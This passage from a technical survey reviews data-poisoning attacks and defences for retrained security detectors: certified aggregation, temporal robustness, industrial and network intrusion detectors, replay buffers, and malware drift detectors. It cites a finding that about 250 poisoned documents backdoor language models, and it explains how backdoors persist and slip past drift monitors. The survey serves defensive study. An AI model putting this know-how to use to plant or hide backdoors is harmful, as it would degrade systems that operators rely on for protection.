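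*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each record in several models, which gives larger certificates. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger would not fool models trained without poison. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may be little room for a much better scheme.

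### Limiting the attacker's time

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, object that the number of poisoned records is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when adding more takes almost no extra work. They let the attacker insert or remove any number of records and instead limit the attack's earliness and duration. Earliness is the number of periods from the first poisoned record to the end of data collection, and duration is the number from the first poisoned record to the last. The guarantee assumes only that attackers cannot set a record's timestamp directly, so no poisoned record carries a date from before the attack began or after it ended.

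Temporal aggregation trains one new model per period on the latest w periods of data, and the latest k models vote. An attack that began τ periods ago can have affected only the last τ models, and one that lasted τ periods can have affected at most τ + w − 1 consecutive models. Suppose 24 monthly models, each trained on a single month, vote 20 to 4. Changing seven votes would still leave a majority of 13 to 11, so no attack lasting seven months or less can change the answer, even if it poisoned every record in those months.

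Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. Each model was a single linear layer, with about 31,500 trained parameters, on top of a fixed language model. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the guarantee covered a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was slightly below the 54% of a model trained on the latest month alone. Wang and Feizi calculated the guarantees on data assumed to be clean and did not attack the models.

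The certificate is also valid on data that may already be poisoned. It then gives the minimum time a past attack must have lasted to have changed the answer, which is useful because operators rarely know whether their data are clean.

Network sensors and payment databases record their own timestamps, so the central assumption is more plausible there than an assumed limit on the number of records. But a false dispute can change the label of a payment made weeks before the attacker became active, so the operator would have to date each record by when its label arrived rather than when the payment took place.

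Short retraining cycles weaken the guarantee. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' card system, which retrained daily on eight days of labels, one day of poison would reach eight models. Outvoting them would take at least 17 models in total, with data going back 24 days plus the label delay. Drift also affects older models more. In Wang and Feizi's experiments, training on the latest twelve months instead of the latest month cut accuracy on world news headlines from 59% to 26%, although it raised accuracy on travel headlines from 52% to 62%.

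The guarantee never covers poisoning of more than half the voting models, so a slow attacker can exceed that limit by continuing for long enough. Forcing the attacker to continue for most of a year still helps, because it gives other defences more time and data to find the poison.

### Attackers who adapt at every update

Temporal aggregation restricts when the attacker can act. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) instead considers an attacker with full white-box knowledge who watches the model after every update and chooses the next poisoned record accordingly. Each new record is poisoned with a fixed probability, and otherwise comes from a fixed honest distribution. Poisoned records must lie within a permitted region, as they would if the system normalised its inputs or filtered outliers.

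The proof bounds the attacker's long-run average gain using a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. For each state and each permitted poisoned record, the proof adds the attacker's current gain to the expected change in λ at the next update. The largest total is an upper bound on the average gain, because the changes in λ cancel out over time. Any λ gives a valid bound, and the bound is tight if λ is chosen well.

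The moving mean is an example. Let the gain be d, the distance the mean has moved, and let λ = nd/(1 − v). The earlier formula for the average change in d implies that λ changes by vr/(1 − v) − d per record on average. Adding the gain d to this change gives vr/(1 − v) in every state, which is the limit found above. Bose and colleagues fix the permitted region in advance, but the argument also works when the region moves with the mean.

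The bounds on poisoning damage cover two kinds of model, an estimate of a mean and a linear classifier. The researchers tested them on means in 20 dimensions, pairs of image classes, and a linear model that scored chatbot responses for helpfulness. On the images, with poisoning probabilities of 1% to 5%, the damage from every attack they tried stayed below the bound. They also used the bounds to choose how strongly to regularise the classifier, or how much noise to add to the estimated mean. They left deep learning to future work.

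This fits a reactive attacker better than any static certificate does, but it still assumes that honest data doesn't change over time. A long-run average can also hide short periods of severe damage, and an intruder may need the detector to fail for only an hour.

### Certificates from 2026

Two newer certificates go further on static datasets. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, express the poisoning, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem, whose solution gives the worst possible attack and therefore an exact guarantee. They tested it on linear models with 80 to 320 training records. With 100 records, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were changed. Earlier methods, which use looser approximations, could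 not guarantee any accuracy on these datasets. The proof fixes the random starting point and the order of the training records. An operator would have to repeat the calculation at every retraining.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train many models on random samples of the data, which leave out most of the poison, and add random noise to the records to blur the rest. On images of the digits 1 and 7, with 2% of the training set poisoned, the method guaranteed correct answers on more than 45% of test images, even if the attacker also added a small trigger to the test image. An earlier method gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned.

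This took 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The threat model also fits live detectors poorly, because it lets the attacker replace training records but not insert or delete them, whereas outsiders who send traffic can add records but cannot alter or delete anyone else's. The backdoor results also assume a limit on how far each poisoned record differs from the original, but a newly sent flow has no original.

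*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) uses security data, in the form of 2,381 features of Windows program files, but its guarantee covers evasion, not poisoning. None of these certificates covers a security model that its operator retrains on drifting data.

### Count and share

Some of these guarantees assume a limit on the number of poisoned records, and others assume a limit on their share. How far poisoning shifts the moving mean depends on the share, because honest records offset the poisoned ones. Doubling the honest traffic nearly halves the effect of a small, fixed number of poisoned records.

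Adding more honest records may not weaken a backdoor, because honest records seldom contain the trigger and so provide almost no evidence against the false rule that the poison teaches. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more text.

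If intrusion detectors behave the same way, keeping all past data would protect against a gradual shift but not against a backdoor. A short training window removes old poison completely if the operator trains from scratch, but it also lets an attacker control a high share of the training data sooner.

Benchmarks that report only a percentage don't show whether an attacker must insert more records to poison a larger dataset. At Spelter and colleagues' figure of 0.001%, ten records would be enough in a dataset of a million. An operator with 100 million records would need to know whether an attacker must insert a thousand records or still only ten.

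## Experiments on network and industrial intrusion detection

In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned a network detector over a series of weekly retrainings. The detector monitored traffic volumes on the links of Abilene, a research network spanning the United States. It used principal component analysis to find the few patterns in which the volumes usually varied together, and raised an alert when too much of the traffic departed from them.

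The attacker wanted to flood one route through the network without raising an alert, and prepared by sending extra traffic along it, which made the route's volume vary more. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variance, so the next retraining shifted one of the "normal" patterns towards that route. In the slow version of the attack, the extra traffic grew a little every week, and a later flood became much more likely to go undetected.

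The robust replacement measures spread by the median distance from the centre instead of the variance. Suppose 100 readings all lie 10 units from the centre and an attacker pushes five of them out to 100 units. The average squared distance rises from 100 to 595, but the median distance is still 10. Poisoning disrupted the original detector's balance between false alarms and missed attacks but had little effect on the robust detector. A change to more than half of the readings still moves the median, which lets the detector follow lasting drift but also limits its protection.

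### Learning only from data that raised no alert

A simpler safeguard is to retrain only on data that the current detector accepted. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) attacked a detector retrained this way. Industrial control systems are the computers that run plants such as waterworks. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce normal sensor readings. It raised an alert when several readings in a row differed from its reconstruction by more than a threshold.

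The attacker controlled one sensor, such as a water-level gauge, and had white-box knowledge of the detector, including its retraining schedule. The attacker wanted to make a tank overflow or run dry by reporting a false level, without raising an alert. The attacker had to send the same false readings to the plant's controller and the detector.

The rule rejects readings far from normal, so the attacker has to approach the target in steps that the current detector accepts. The retrained model must also keep accepting normal readings, because a burst of false alarms would reveal the attack. But each accepted step moves the model, so the next can go further. Suppose a detector accepts readings up to 0.2 above what it expects, and each retraining moves its expectation halfway to the highest reading it accepted. The expectation rises by 0.1 each time, so a false reading 1.0 above normal passes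 after eight retrainings. With a threshold of 0.1, it takes 18. The rule slows the attack in the same way as the radius around a moving mean, but here the total shift has no proven limit.

Kravchik and colleagues used a week of normal data from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant that a Singapore university built for research. They recreated seven attacks that falsify a water level. For each new batch of poison, they retrained the original model on that batch and the last part of the training data. A simple method moved the false readings step by step towards the target, while a second method used the model's gradients to choose the readings. The table shows how many of the seven attacks each method hid within 300 attempts, by the number of consecutive readings the detector processed together.

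| Readings processed together | Simple method: attacks hidden | Batches of poison | Gradient method: attacks hidden | Batches of poison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

Each batch required one retraining, so 39 batches would take over a month at a plant that retrains daily and nine months at one that retrains weekly. Kravchik and colleagues think that natural changes in the plant would spoil such a long attack, or that an operator would notice it. In tests on artificial signals, large attacks often needed several times as much poison as there was original training data. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, because one attempt took 28 to 84 seconds on a rented server, so even 300 attempts would fit into a working day.

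They tested three defences. Processing more readings together made poisoning harder, as the table shows, but reduced the detector's F1 score from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. Lowering the threshold also helped, and on the SWaT data it could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 before false positives appeared. The third defence ran two models side by side, one for short sequences and one for long ones, and raised an alert if either did. On artificial signals, an attack that needed five or eight batches to succeed against one model needed 62 to succeed against both.

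The false positive figure is probably too low for a plant that changes. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work in which drift made a detector trained on one dataset useless on another recorded later at the same testbed. With a threshold of 0.05, a change like that would raise alerts on legitimate readings, and the no-alert rule would then exclude those readings from retraining. The detector would keep raising false alerts until someone approved the new readings by hand.

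### Backdoors in correctly labelled traffic

Unlike the water-plant attack, which had to widen what the detector accepts, a backdoor affects only traffic that carries the trigger. Severi, Boboila and colleagues tested how well backdoors work in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023). Their attacker could add traffic but could not alter labels or remove anyone else's records. The attacker also had some clean labelled data similar to the victim's and, in some tests, could query the detector.

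The main data were recordings of Neris, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), among ordinary traffic at a university. The classifiers worked on summaries of connections over 30 seconds. When 0.1% of the training records carried the trigger, a classifier built from decision trees labelled up to 70% of the botnet records with the same trigger as harmless. At 1%, the figure was 95%. F1 on clean data fell by less than 0.037 on average, so an ordinary release test might well miss the backdoor.

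The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of features. When a neural network used features that an autoencoder had learned from blocks of 100 connections, 1% poison gave the attack a success rate of only 6.6%, and 10% poison raised it to 63%. However, the attack had been designed for the statistical summaries, and an attacker who planned for learned features might do better.

Severi and colleagues then tried to find the poison with an isolation forest, a common outlier detector, trained on a clean tenth of the training data. At 1% poison, its F1 score for finding poisoned records was between 0.012 and 0.019, while flagging every record would score about 0.02. An operator who relied on the isolation forest would therefore either miss nearly all the poison or discard many clean records with it.

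They also compared whole datasets and found that the poisoned training set differed less from the clean one than harmless traffic differed between the training and test periods. A monitor set to allow this much drift would also allow the poison. The result is less striking because 99% of the records in the two training sets were the same.

Severi and colleagues trained each model once, so their results cover planting a backdoor but not what happens to it at the next update.

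### Separating backdoored records from new ones

Yudin and colleagues at the research company Peraton Labs designed their noise test to stop backdoored records from entering the next training set while letting drifted ones through. They assume the worst case, in which the current model already contains the backdoor. The test replaces some of a record's most important features with values from a random malicious record, repeats this 100 times, and measures how far the model's "malicious" score moves on average. If the record carries a trigger, the replacements tend to damage the trigger, and the score changes sharply.

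The network data came from four harmless applications and four botnets. Yudin and colleagues put triggers in 5% of the harmless training records and left one application or botnet out of training to simulate drift. The backdoors worked 77% to 86% of the time. In one of these models, replacing 100 features changed the score by about 225% for backdoored records, 150% for unseen Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic.

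Across the models, the test worked best with a cut-off of roughly 140% to 160%. The unseen Gmail traffic averaged about the same, so at that noise level the test could reject much of the harmless traffic from a new application. When the unseen class was the Tinba botnet, its records moved no more than familiar ones, and the test easily separated them from the backdoored records. The number of false positives therefore depends on the kind of new traffic that arrives, which an operator cannot know in advance.

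DUBIOUS, an earlier method from the same group, caught 96% of the backdoored records but misclassified 32% of all records, most of them harmless ones that it flagged as poisoned. On the Gmail traffic, the error rate rose to 72%.

A second experiment used 152,188 Android apps, with 2% poison and unseen malware families as the drift. The models were hardly better than guessing on those families, so an operator would badly need records from them for retraining. Those records also looked the most like the backdoored ones in the noise test. Yudin and colleagues did not retrain a model on the records that passed the test. If the test removed honest records, the next model would have been worse at handling new behaviour.

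### Stored examples that carry poison forward

Some detectors keep a replay buffer of past records so that they don't forget old attacks as they learn new ones. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* tested what happens when an attacker corrupts this buffer.

The experiment used about 1.1 million flows from CICIDS2017, a public dataset, and taught the model eight types of traffic in four stages. The buffer held 1%, 5% or 10% of the earlier training flows of each type. The attacker could change the records in the buffer but not the model, which is much more access than an outsider who can only send traffic would have.

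The first attack gave every record in the replay buffer a wrong label. With a buffer size of 1%, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053. A model with no buffer scored 0.0052 because it had forgotten everything before the last stage. The two attack types in that stage make up 0.52% of the test flows, so both models apparently classified those correctly and nearly everything else incorrectly. The poisoning removed the benefit of replay, and any release test would reveal the drop in accuracy.

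The second attack planted a backdoor by changing the timing features of some stored records and labelling them harmless. Accuracy stayed at 0.9992 with the 1% buffer and 0.9776 with the 10% buffer. In six of the nine measurements, between 95% and 100% of the attack flows with the trigger passed as harmless. The other three measurements exceeded 100% because the method of estimating success failed when few flows had the trigger or when the attacker had targeted the same class before.

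The average F1 score, weighted equally across traffic types, fell more clearly than accuracy, from 0.9957 to 0.9679 with the small buffer and 0.8933 with the large one, so checking each class separately might have given the operator some warning. The study tested no defence, but it recommends protecting the buffer against tampering and periodically rechecking its labels and features.

The attacker poisoned the buffer again after every stage, so the results do not show how long a single corruption lasts. An outsider would also have to get poisoned records into the buffer. If the buffer keeps a random 1% of each type, an attacker who sends 1,000 poisoned flows can expect it to store about ten. Random selection reduces the number of poisoned records but not their share of the buffer, and the model can train on each one again at every update until the system discards it.

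### Adversarial training on a stream

Some detectors update their model as records arrive, with no separate retraining step. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested adversarial training on five such detectors, all based on decision trees. AutoML is software that chooses and configures a learning method. The data were IoTID20, a public collection of traffic from smart-home devices. The attacker changed either the labels or the features of 0%, 40% or 100% of the training records.

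The defence makes an extra training record for each batch by applying the same kind of attack as the attacker. This resembles ordinary adversarial training when the attack is feature noise, but with label flipping the operator deliberately adds mislabelled records, even when nobody is attacking. The table gives accuracy under label flipping without the defence and then with it.

| Learner | No poison | 40% flipped | 100% flipped |
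| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.058 → 0.058 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.942 → 0.942 | 0.942 → 0.058 | 0.058 → 0.703 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 0.898 → 0.429 | 0.191 → 0.296 | 0.058 → 0.543 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 0.936 → 0.112 | 0.286 → 0.153 | 0.055 → 0.906 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.942 → 0.123 | 0.839 → 0.076 | 0.058 → 0.058 |

Nwokoye and colleagues emphasise that Streaming Random Patches, with the defence, reached an accuracy of 0.906 when every label was wrong. But the same defence cut that learner's accuracy on clean data from 0.936 to 0.112, and at 40% poison it made four of the five learners worse. The good result probably comes from the design of the test. The scores suggest that there were only two classes, so flipping a label twice restores the correct one. If the attacker flips every label, which a real attacker is unlikely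 to do, the "poison" that the defence adds is correctly labelled data.

The undefended models are also a weak baseline. A model that always chose the larger class would score the same 0.942 accuracy and the same precision. It would flag every harmless record if that class is attack traffic, and detect no attacks if it is harmless traffic. Two learners withstood 40% flipped labels, perhaps only because they kept predicting the same class for every record.

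Feature noise did much less harm. Even when it affected every training record, all five undefended learners had accuracies between 0.934 and 0.942. The defence raised Leveraging Bagging's accuracy at 40% noise from 0.607 to 0.904, but reduced the Hoeffding Tree's accuracy on clean data from 0.942 to 0.686. Nwokoye and colleagues left repeated runs and significance tests to future work, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

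### Whether retraining washes poison out

The evidence that regular retraining can counter an attack without any special defence comes partly from work on evasion. In *Adversarial Evasion Attacks Practicality in Networks* (2023), elShehaby and Matrawy found that continuous retraining made evasion attacks on network detectors less effective, even without adversarial training. An attacker designs an evasive record to get past one version of a model, and the next version may draw its boundary elsewhere. Poisoning differs from evasion because poisoned training data can influence where the next version draws that boundary.

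Ordinary backdoors sometimes fade. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) trained an image classifier on five tasks in turn and planted backdoors during the first. In an example with one image, three well-known kinds of backdoor stopped working at the second, third and fourth task. Learning new tasks changed the parameters that had linked the trigger to the wrong answer.

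Guo and colleagues then designed two backdoors to last through later training. Both kept average success rates of about 90% or more over the five tasks, compared with 73% to 75% for ordinary backdoors. One concentrates the backdoor in the parameters that matter most to the task during which the attacker plants it, because later training changes those least. In one measurement, such parameters changed by an average of 0.05 over four further tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen ones. In a test on text, a backdoor of this kind still worked 85% of the time at the tenth task.

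Two existing defences hardly helped once the attacker had adapted to them. They reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 89.5% and 88% respectively, and lowered accuracy by two and four percentage points.

To create these lasting backdoors, the attacker must either tamper with the training code or control the whole training process for one task, because poisoned data alone is not enough. An attacker could have that access if the operator starts from a model that someone else trained, but an outsider who only sends traffic does not. The fading of the ordinary backdoors is more relevant to that outsider, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would also happen in a live detector.

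Each of the five tasks involved different kinds of image, which encourages forgetting, whereas harmless traffic never disappears from a live network. In the replay experiments on CICIDS2017, a model without a buffer ended with an accuracy of 0.0052 when harmless traffic appeared only in the first stage, but 0.77 when it appeared in all four. A detector that forgets less may also keep a backdoor for longer.

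Guo and colleagues compared ordinary backdoors with their own under two learning methods. One stores no old records, and the other replays artificial records that a second model generates. Neither method trains again on the original poisoned records, whereas an ordinary replay buffer or cumulative retraining would.

An attacker can also plant the backdoor again. If it works 95% of the time at first and each retraining cuts its success rate by a fifth, it works only 31% of the time after five retrainings. An attacker who replants it at every third retraining keeps the rate above 60%.

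Under the no-alert rule, the attacker may not need to poison the training data separately. A malicious flow that carries the trigger raises no alert, so the system adds it to the next training set as harmless traffic. Each successful use of the backdoor therefore adds another poisoned record, and regular use could preserve the backdoor through retrainings that would otherwise have weakened it.

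## Experiments on drift detectors that choose the retraining data

An operator can break that loop by having analysts label new records before the model is trained on them. But analysts can label only a few. An antivirus company may receive hundreds of thousands of new files a day, according to *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023). Many pipelines therefore use a drift detector to select the files the current model is most likely to misclassify. Analysts label those files, and the operator adds them to the training set.

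An attacker therefore needs poisoned files that look new enough for the drift detector to select, and later malware that looks familiar enough to escape review.

The best evidence on such pipelines comes from malware detection, because researchers have several years of dated samples labelled by many antivirus engines. Malware also drifts quickly. Chen and colleagues trained an Android classifier on a year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They also describe DroidEvolver, a detector that labelled new apps itself to avoid the cost of analysts. Later work found that DroidEvolver quickly poisoned itself, with no attacker involved.

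### How CADE and Transcendent score a file

CADE uses an autoencoder to compress a file's features into a short list of numbers, which give the file's position in a learned space. Training pulls files of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The autoencoder must also rebuild the original features from the compressed ones, and this requirement affects how it responds to poison.

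CADE scores a new file by measuring its distance d from the centre of a class and comparing it with m, the median distance of that class's training files. Yang and colleagues give the anomaly score as |d − m|/(bm), where b is a constant. If b is 1 and m is 2, a file at distance 8 scores 3. CADE repeats this for every class and keeps the lowest score, so a file counts as drifted only if it is unlike every known class.

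*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) presented Transcendent, which ranks a new file against the training files. The file's p-value for a class is the share of that class's training files that are at least as unusual as the new one. Suppose the p-value is 0.32 for "harmless" and 0.08 for "malware", and the classifier predicts "harmless". The prediction's credibility is 0.32, the p-value of the predicted class, and its confidence is 0.92, or 1 minus the highest p-value of any other class. Barbero and colleagues quarantine predictions that score too low until an expert can examine the files. Yang and colleagues multiply the two scores, which gives 0.29 here, and send the files with the lowest products to analysts.

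CADE and Transcendent can disagree about the same file. Yang and colleagues' version of Transcendent measures how typical a file is by its distance from the class boundary. A file on the harmless side and far from the boundary therefore counts as typical, but CADE may flag it because it is also far from the centre of the harmless class.

### The monthly labelling loop

Choosing records for analysts to label and then retraining on them is called active learning. Chen and colleagues tested it on Android apps from 2012 to 2018, about 90% of them harmless:

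1. Train a classifier on the apps from 2012.
2. Each month, classify the new apps and score how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Have analysts label the most uncertain apps, up to a fixed budget.
4. Add those apps to the training set, update the classifier and test it on the next month's apps.

The uncertainty score, called pseudo loss, is the training error that an app would cause if the classifier's own prediction were the correct label. An app from a new malware family may lie between the known malware and the harmless apps, in which case its nearest neighbours have conflicting labels and the error is high.

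Chen and colleagues found that a classifier they never updated missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14% and their new method missed 9%. Choosing apps by CADE's score worked poorly on this data, and the classifier missed 22% with the same number of labels. They found that when most apps are harmless, CADE often places new malware families close to the harmless apps.

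The experiments did not test poisoning, and they simulated the analysts with antivirus verdicts collected later, so every label arrived immediately and was treated as correct. But the retraining loop clearly changes what a poisoner can achieve. The test months averaged about 4,000 apps, so with a budget of 200, analysts labelled at most 5% of them. An attacker who submits 20 apps supplies only 0.5% of the month's apps, but if the selector picks all 20, they make up 10% of the new training data. The training set also keeps growing, so the attacker's apps are never removed from it.

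Accurate analysts prevent an outsider from getting malware labelled as harmless, but they don't prevent clean-label poisoning, because an analyst looking for malware has little reason to reject a program that really is harmless. Kozák and Jureček (2025) found in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning* that altered harmless programs did more damage as poison than altered malware.

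### Poisoning the classifier and the drift detector together

Yang and colleagues tested clean-label backdoors against a neural-network classifier combined with either CADE or Transcendent. They used two collections:

| | Bodmas (Windows programs) | Androzoo (Android apps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training period | January 2007 to September 2019 | January to December 2019 |
| Training files: malware / harmless | 4,741 / 17,565 | 4,542 / 40,947 |
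| Month for setting the review cut-off | November 2019 | February 2020 |
| Files that month: malware / harmless | 2,494 / 3,718 | 406 / 3,697 |

The grey-box attacker knew 10% of the training files and used them to build substitute models, then used those models to design a trigger. The attacker added the trigger to harmless files, which entered the training set with correct labels. The trigger could only increase a file's feature values, because removing anything from a file might break the program. On Bodmas, the attacker could therefore change only 17 of 2,381 features.

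After retraining, Yang and colleagues added the same trigger to malware. The attack succeeded if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the drift detector did not rank it among the files for review. Analysts could review 500 files in most tests and 200 in one. A limit of 500 is high for Androzoo, where the whole month contained only 406 malicious apps. The researchers averaged all results over 30 runs.

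The classifier alone offered little resistance. With 100 poisoned files in the Bodmas training set, it accepted between 87% and 100% of the malware with the trigger, depending on the substitute model. However, most of this success did not come from poisoning. Yang and colleagues had also tried the same triggers as an evasion attack on a classifier trained without poison:

| Data and trigger | Malware accepted without poison | Malware accepted with poison | Poisoned files |
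| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodmas, smallest trigger | 78–79% | 74–86% | 1,000 |
| Bodmas, largest trigger | 96–100% | 91–100% | 1,000 |
| Androzoo, 50 features | 71–72% | 87–88% | 4,000 |
| Androzoo, 500 features | 95–99% | over 99% | 4,000 |

Poisoning raised the small Androzoo trigger's success rate by about 15 percentage points. With the largest Bodmas trigger, the success rate was already close to its maximum without poisoning, and for one substitute model it was lower with poison than without. The figure of 87% to 100% therefore mainly shows that the classifier was easy to evade, and is weak evidence of how much damage 100 poisoned files do.

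Adding more poison could make the attack less successful when it also had to get past a drift detector built on an autoencoder, as happened with both CADE and Transcendent. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder having to rebuild its inputs. To rebuild many poisoned files accurately, it has to keep them apart in the learned space, but there is limited room near the centre of the harmless class. It therefore learns to place files with the trigger further out, where malware carrying the trigger also looks drifted.

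The distances only partly support this explanation. In one Bodmas test with a small autoencoder, increasing the poison from 100 to 1,000 files raised the average distance of such malware from the harmless centre from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell from 0.63 to 0.59. It also fell slightly with the small autoencoder when the attacker had designed the trigger on a substitute classifier instead of a substitute autoencoder.

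This effect isn't a reliable defence, because an attacker who knows about it can insert fewer files or design the trigger differently. Choosing a drift detector that represents files differently from the classifier may still help. In the evasion tests on Bodmas, the attack succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's own internal representation than when it used an autoencoder's.

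The design leaves out much of the pipeline. Yang and colleagues retrained once, from scratch, so the results don't show whether a backdoor survives the next update or whether an attacker could build one up over several. Every file they inserted was poisoned. In a real month, poisoned files would compete for selection with unpoisoned new ones, and training on the unpoisoned files would also update the model on current software. In the largest test, 4,000 poisoned files entered the training set, eight times the usual review budget, and the team assumed that someone had roughly checked each one. They didn't test any defence designed to find poison, so the benefit of adding sanitisation is unknown from these results.

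### Retraining only when the data change

A drift detector can also decide when to retrain. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared this with retraining at fixed intervals. They took 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware, sorted each family by date and divided it into batches of 50. In each test, a classifier had to tell two of the families apart while one of them changed over time.

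Their main detector, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around most of the samples in one batch and counts how many samples in the next batch fall outside it. If the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside changes by more than a set amount, the system retrains both the classifier and the detector. They compared this detector with a clustering method and with a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. The table gives the results for a neural-network classifier at intermediate settings of each detector.

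| When the classifier is retrained | Average accuracy | Retraining rounds saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| After every batch | 96.7% | none |
| On an alarm from the one-class detector | 94.9% | about 65% |
| On an alarm from the clustering method | 94.8% | about 58% |
| On an alarm from the statistical test | 93.8% | about 69% |

Skipping about two-thirds of the retraining rounds therefore reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. The true reduction could be larger, because Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test data and describe the results as an upper bound. Each retraining used only 30 new samples. The data also contained no harmless software, which made the task easier in one important respect than deciding whether an unknown app is malicious.

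These tests included no attacker. Retraining less often would slow an attack that needs many retraining rounds, such as the gradual attack on the water plant, but it would not necessarily reduce the time that a poisoned model spends in service. Suppose an attacker poisons 5 out of 100 batches and the model always trains on the latest batch alone. If the operator retrains after every batch, all five poisoned batches enter training and each affects the model for one batch, so a poisoned model is in service for five batches. If alarms trigger retraining after only 35 of the 100 batches, spread at random, an average of 1.75 poisoned batches enter training. But each resulting model stays in service for about 2.9 batches, so the average total is still five.

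The attacker does better by making the poisoned batches look new. If all five trigger an alarm, they all enter training and each affects the model for about 2.6 batches, or 13 batches in total. An attacker who has already planted a backdoor would instead want later batches to look familiar, so that the poisoned model stays in service. Drift-triggered retraining saves computing time, but it also gives outsiders some control over when the model is retrained. A fixed maximum interval between retrainings would limit how long an attacker could keep a backdoored model in service, but it would not stop poisoned batches from triggering retraining.

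### Attempts to separate hostile drift from honest drift

An ordinary drift alarm gives little indication of whether a change in the data is malicious. Nwokoye and colleagues ran a common drift detector, which tracks the gaps between a model's successive errors, on their poisoned smart-home traffic. Only a small share of the alarms coincided with poisoning, and the researchers warn against treating an alarm as proof of an attack.

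For malware, the distinction is also hard to define. Barbero and colleagues point out that malware authors change their programs largely to avoid detection, so attackers cause much of the drift. The operator still wants the model to learn from this drift, but needs to exclude data that would teach the model something false or plant a trigger.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) describes an early approach that withholds some important features from the model that makes the predictions and gives them to a second, hidden model. An attacker who has studied only the first model's behaviour may change the features it uses and leave the others alone, which makes the two models disagree. In the experiments, disagreement jumped when the attack began and was otherwise fairly stable. The method is suited to detecting attackers who alter existing malicious records. If an attacker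 instead poisons the training data with entirely new, correctly labelled records, the two models may not disagree.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream*, designed a drift detector to ignore poisoned data. They say false drift can make a model adapt when nothing has changed, interfere with adaptation to a real change, or waste analysts' time on records that only look informative. Their detector is a small neural network that learns a compressed summary of the stream and uses it to reconstruct each new batch. It tracks the trend in the reconstruction error and signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps to predict the next one.

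Two additions make it more robust. One limits how strongly extreme records can influence the network's updates. The other models noise in the inputs and switches off inputs that appear corrupted. When each was tested separately, the first helped more against scattered false labels, and the second helped more against groups of false records.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared the robust detector with five standard drift detectors on 12 data streams, including an old intrusion dataset and botnet traffic from connected devices. In one set of tests, they gave 5% to 25% of records a random wrong label. In another, they inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial records. With the robust detector, the classifier's accuracy did not fall sharply even when 25% of labels were wrong, whereas with the other detectors it often fell close to random guessing. The artificial records made up at most about 2.5%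 of any stream, but they damaged the classifiers with standard detectors even more than the wrong labels did.

These are good results against careless poisoning, but the simulated attacks are not much like what a patient attacker would do. Random wrong labels push the model in no particular direction, and a block of 250 artificial records arrives all at once. Nobody chose the records to get past this detector or adjusted them after seeing how it responded. The design also relies on genuine drift becoming steadily more common in the stream, while attacks come and go and remain a small share of it. Slow poisoning can imitate this gradual increase. Poison that stays within the detector's limits may also shift what it treats as normal, as with the moving mean.

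*What Changed?* (2026) presents a newer method that distinguishes changes in the inputs alone (virtual drift) from changes in how inputs relate to their correct labels (real drift), and recommends retraining only for real drift. This could reduce the labelling needed, but it does not separate legitimate changes from attacks. If an attacker mislabelled many records, the change would look like real drift, and the method would recommend retraining on the false labels. Clean-label poison could look like virtual drift, as would a legitimate new app.

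### Changes that a drift detector cannot see

Poison can also enter through changes that raise no alarm. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes a common type of detector must miss. Such a detector compares the data in two time windows and finds no drift if the average distribution is the same in both, however much the data changes within each window.

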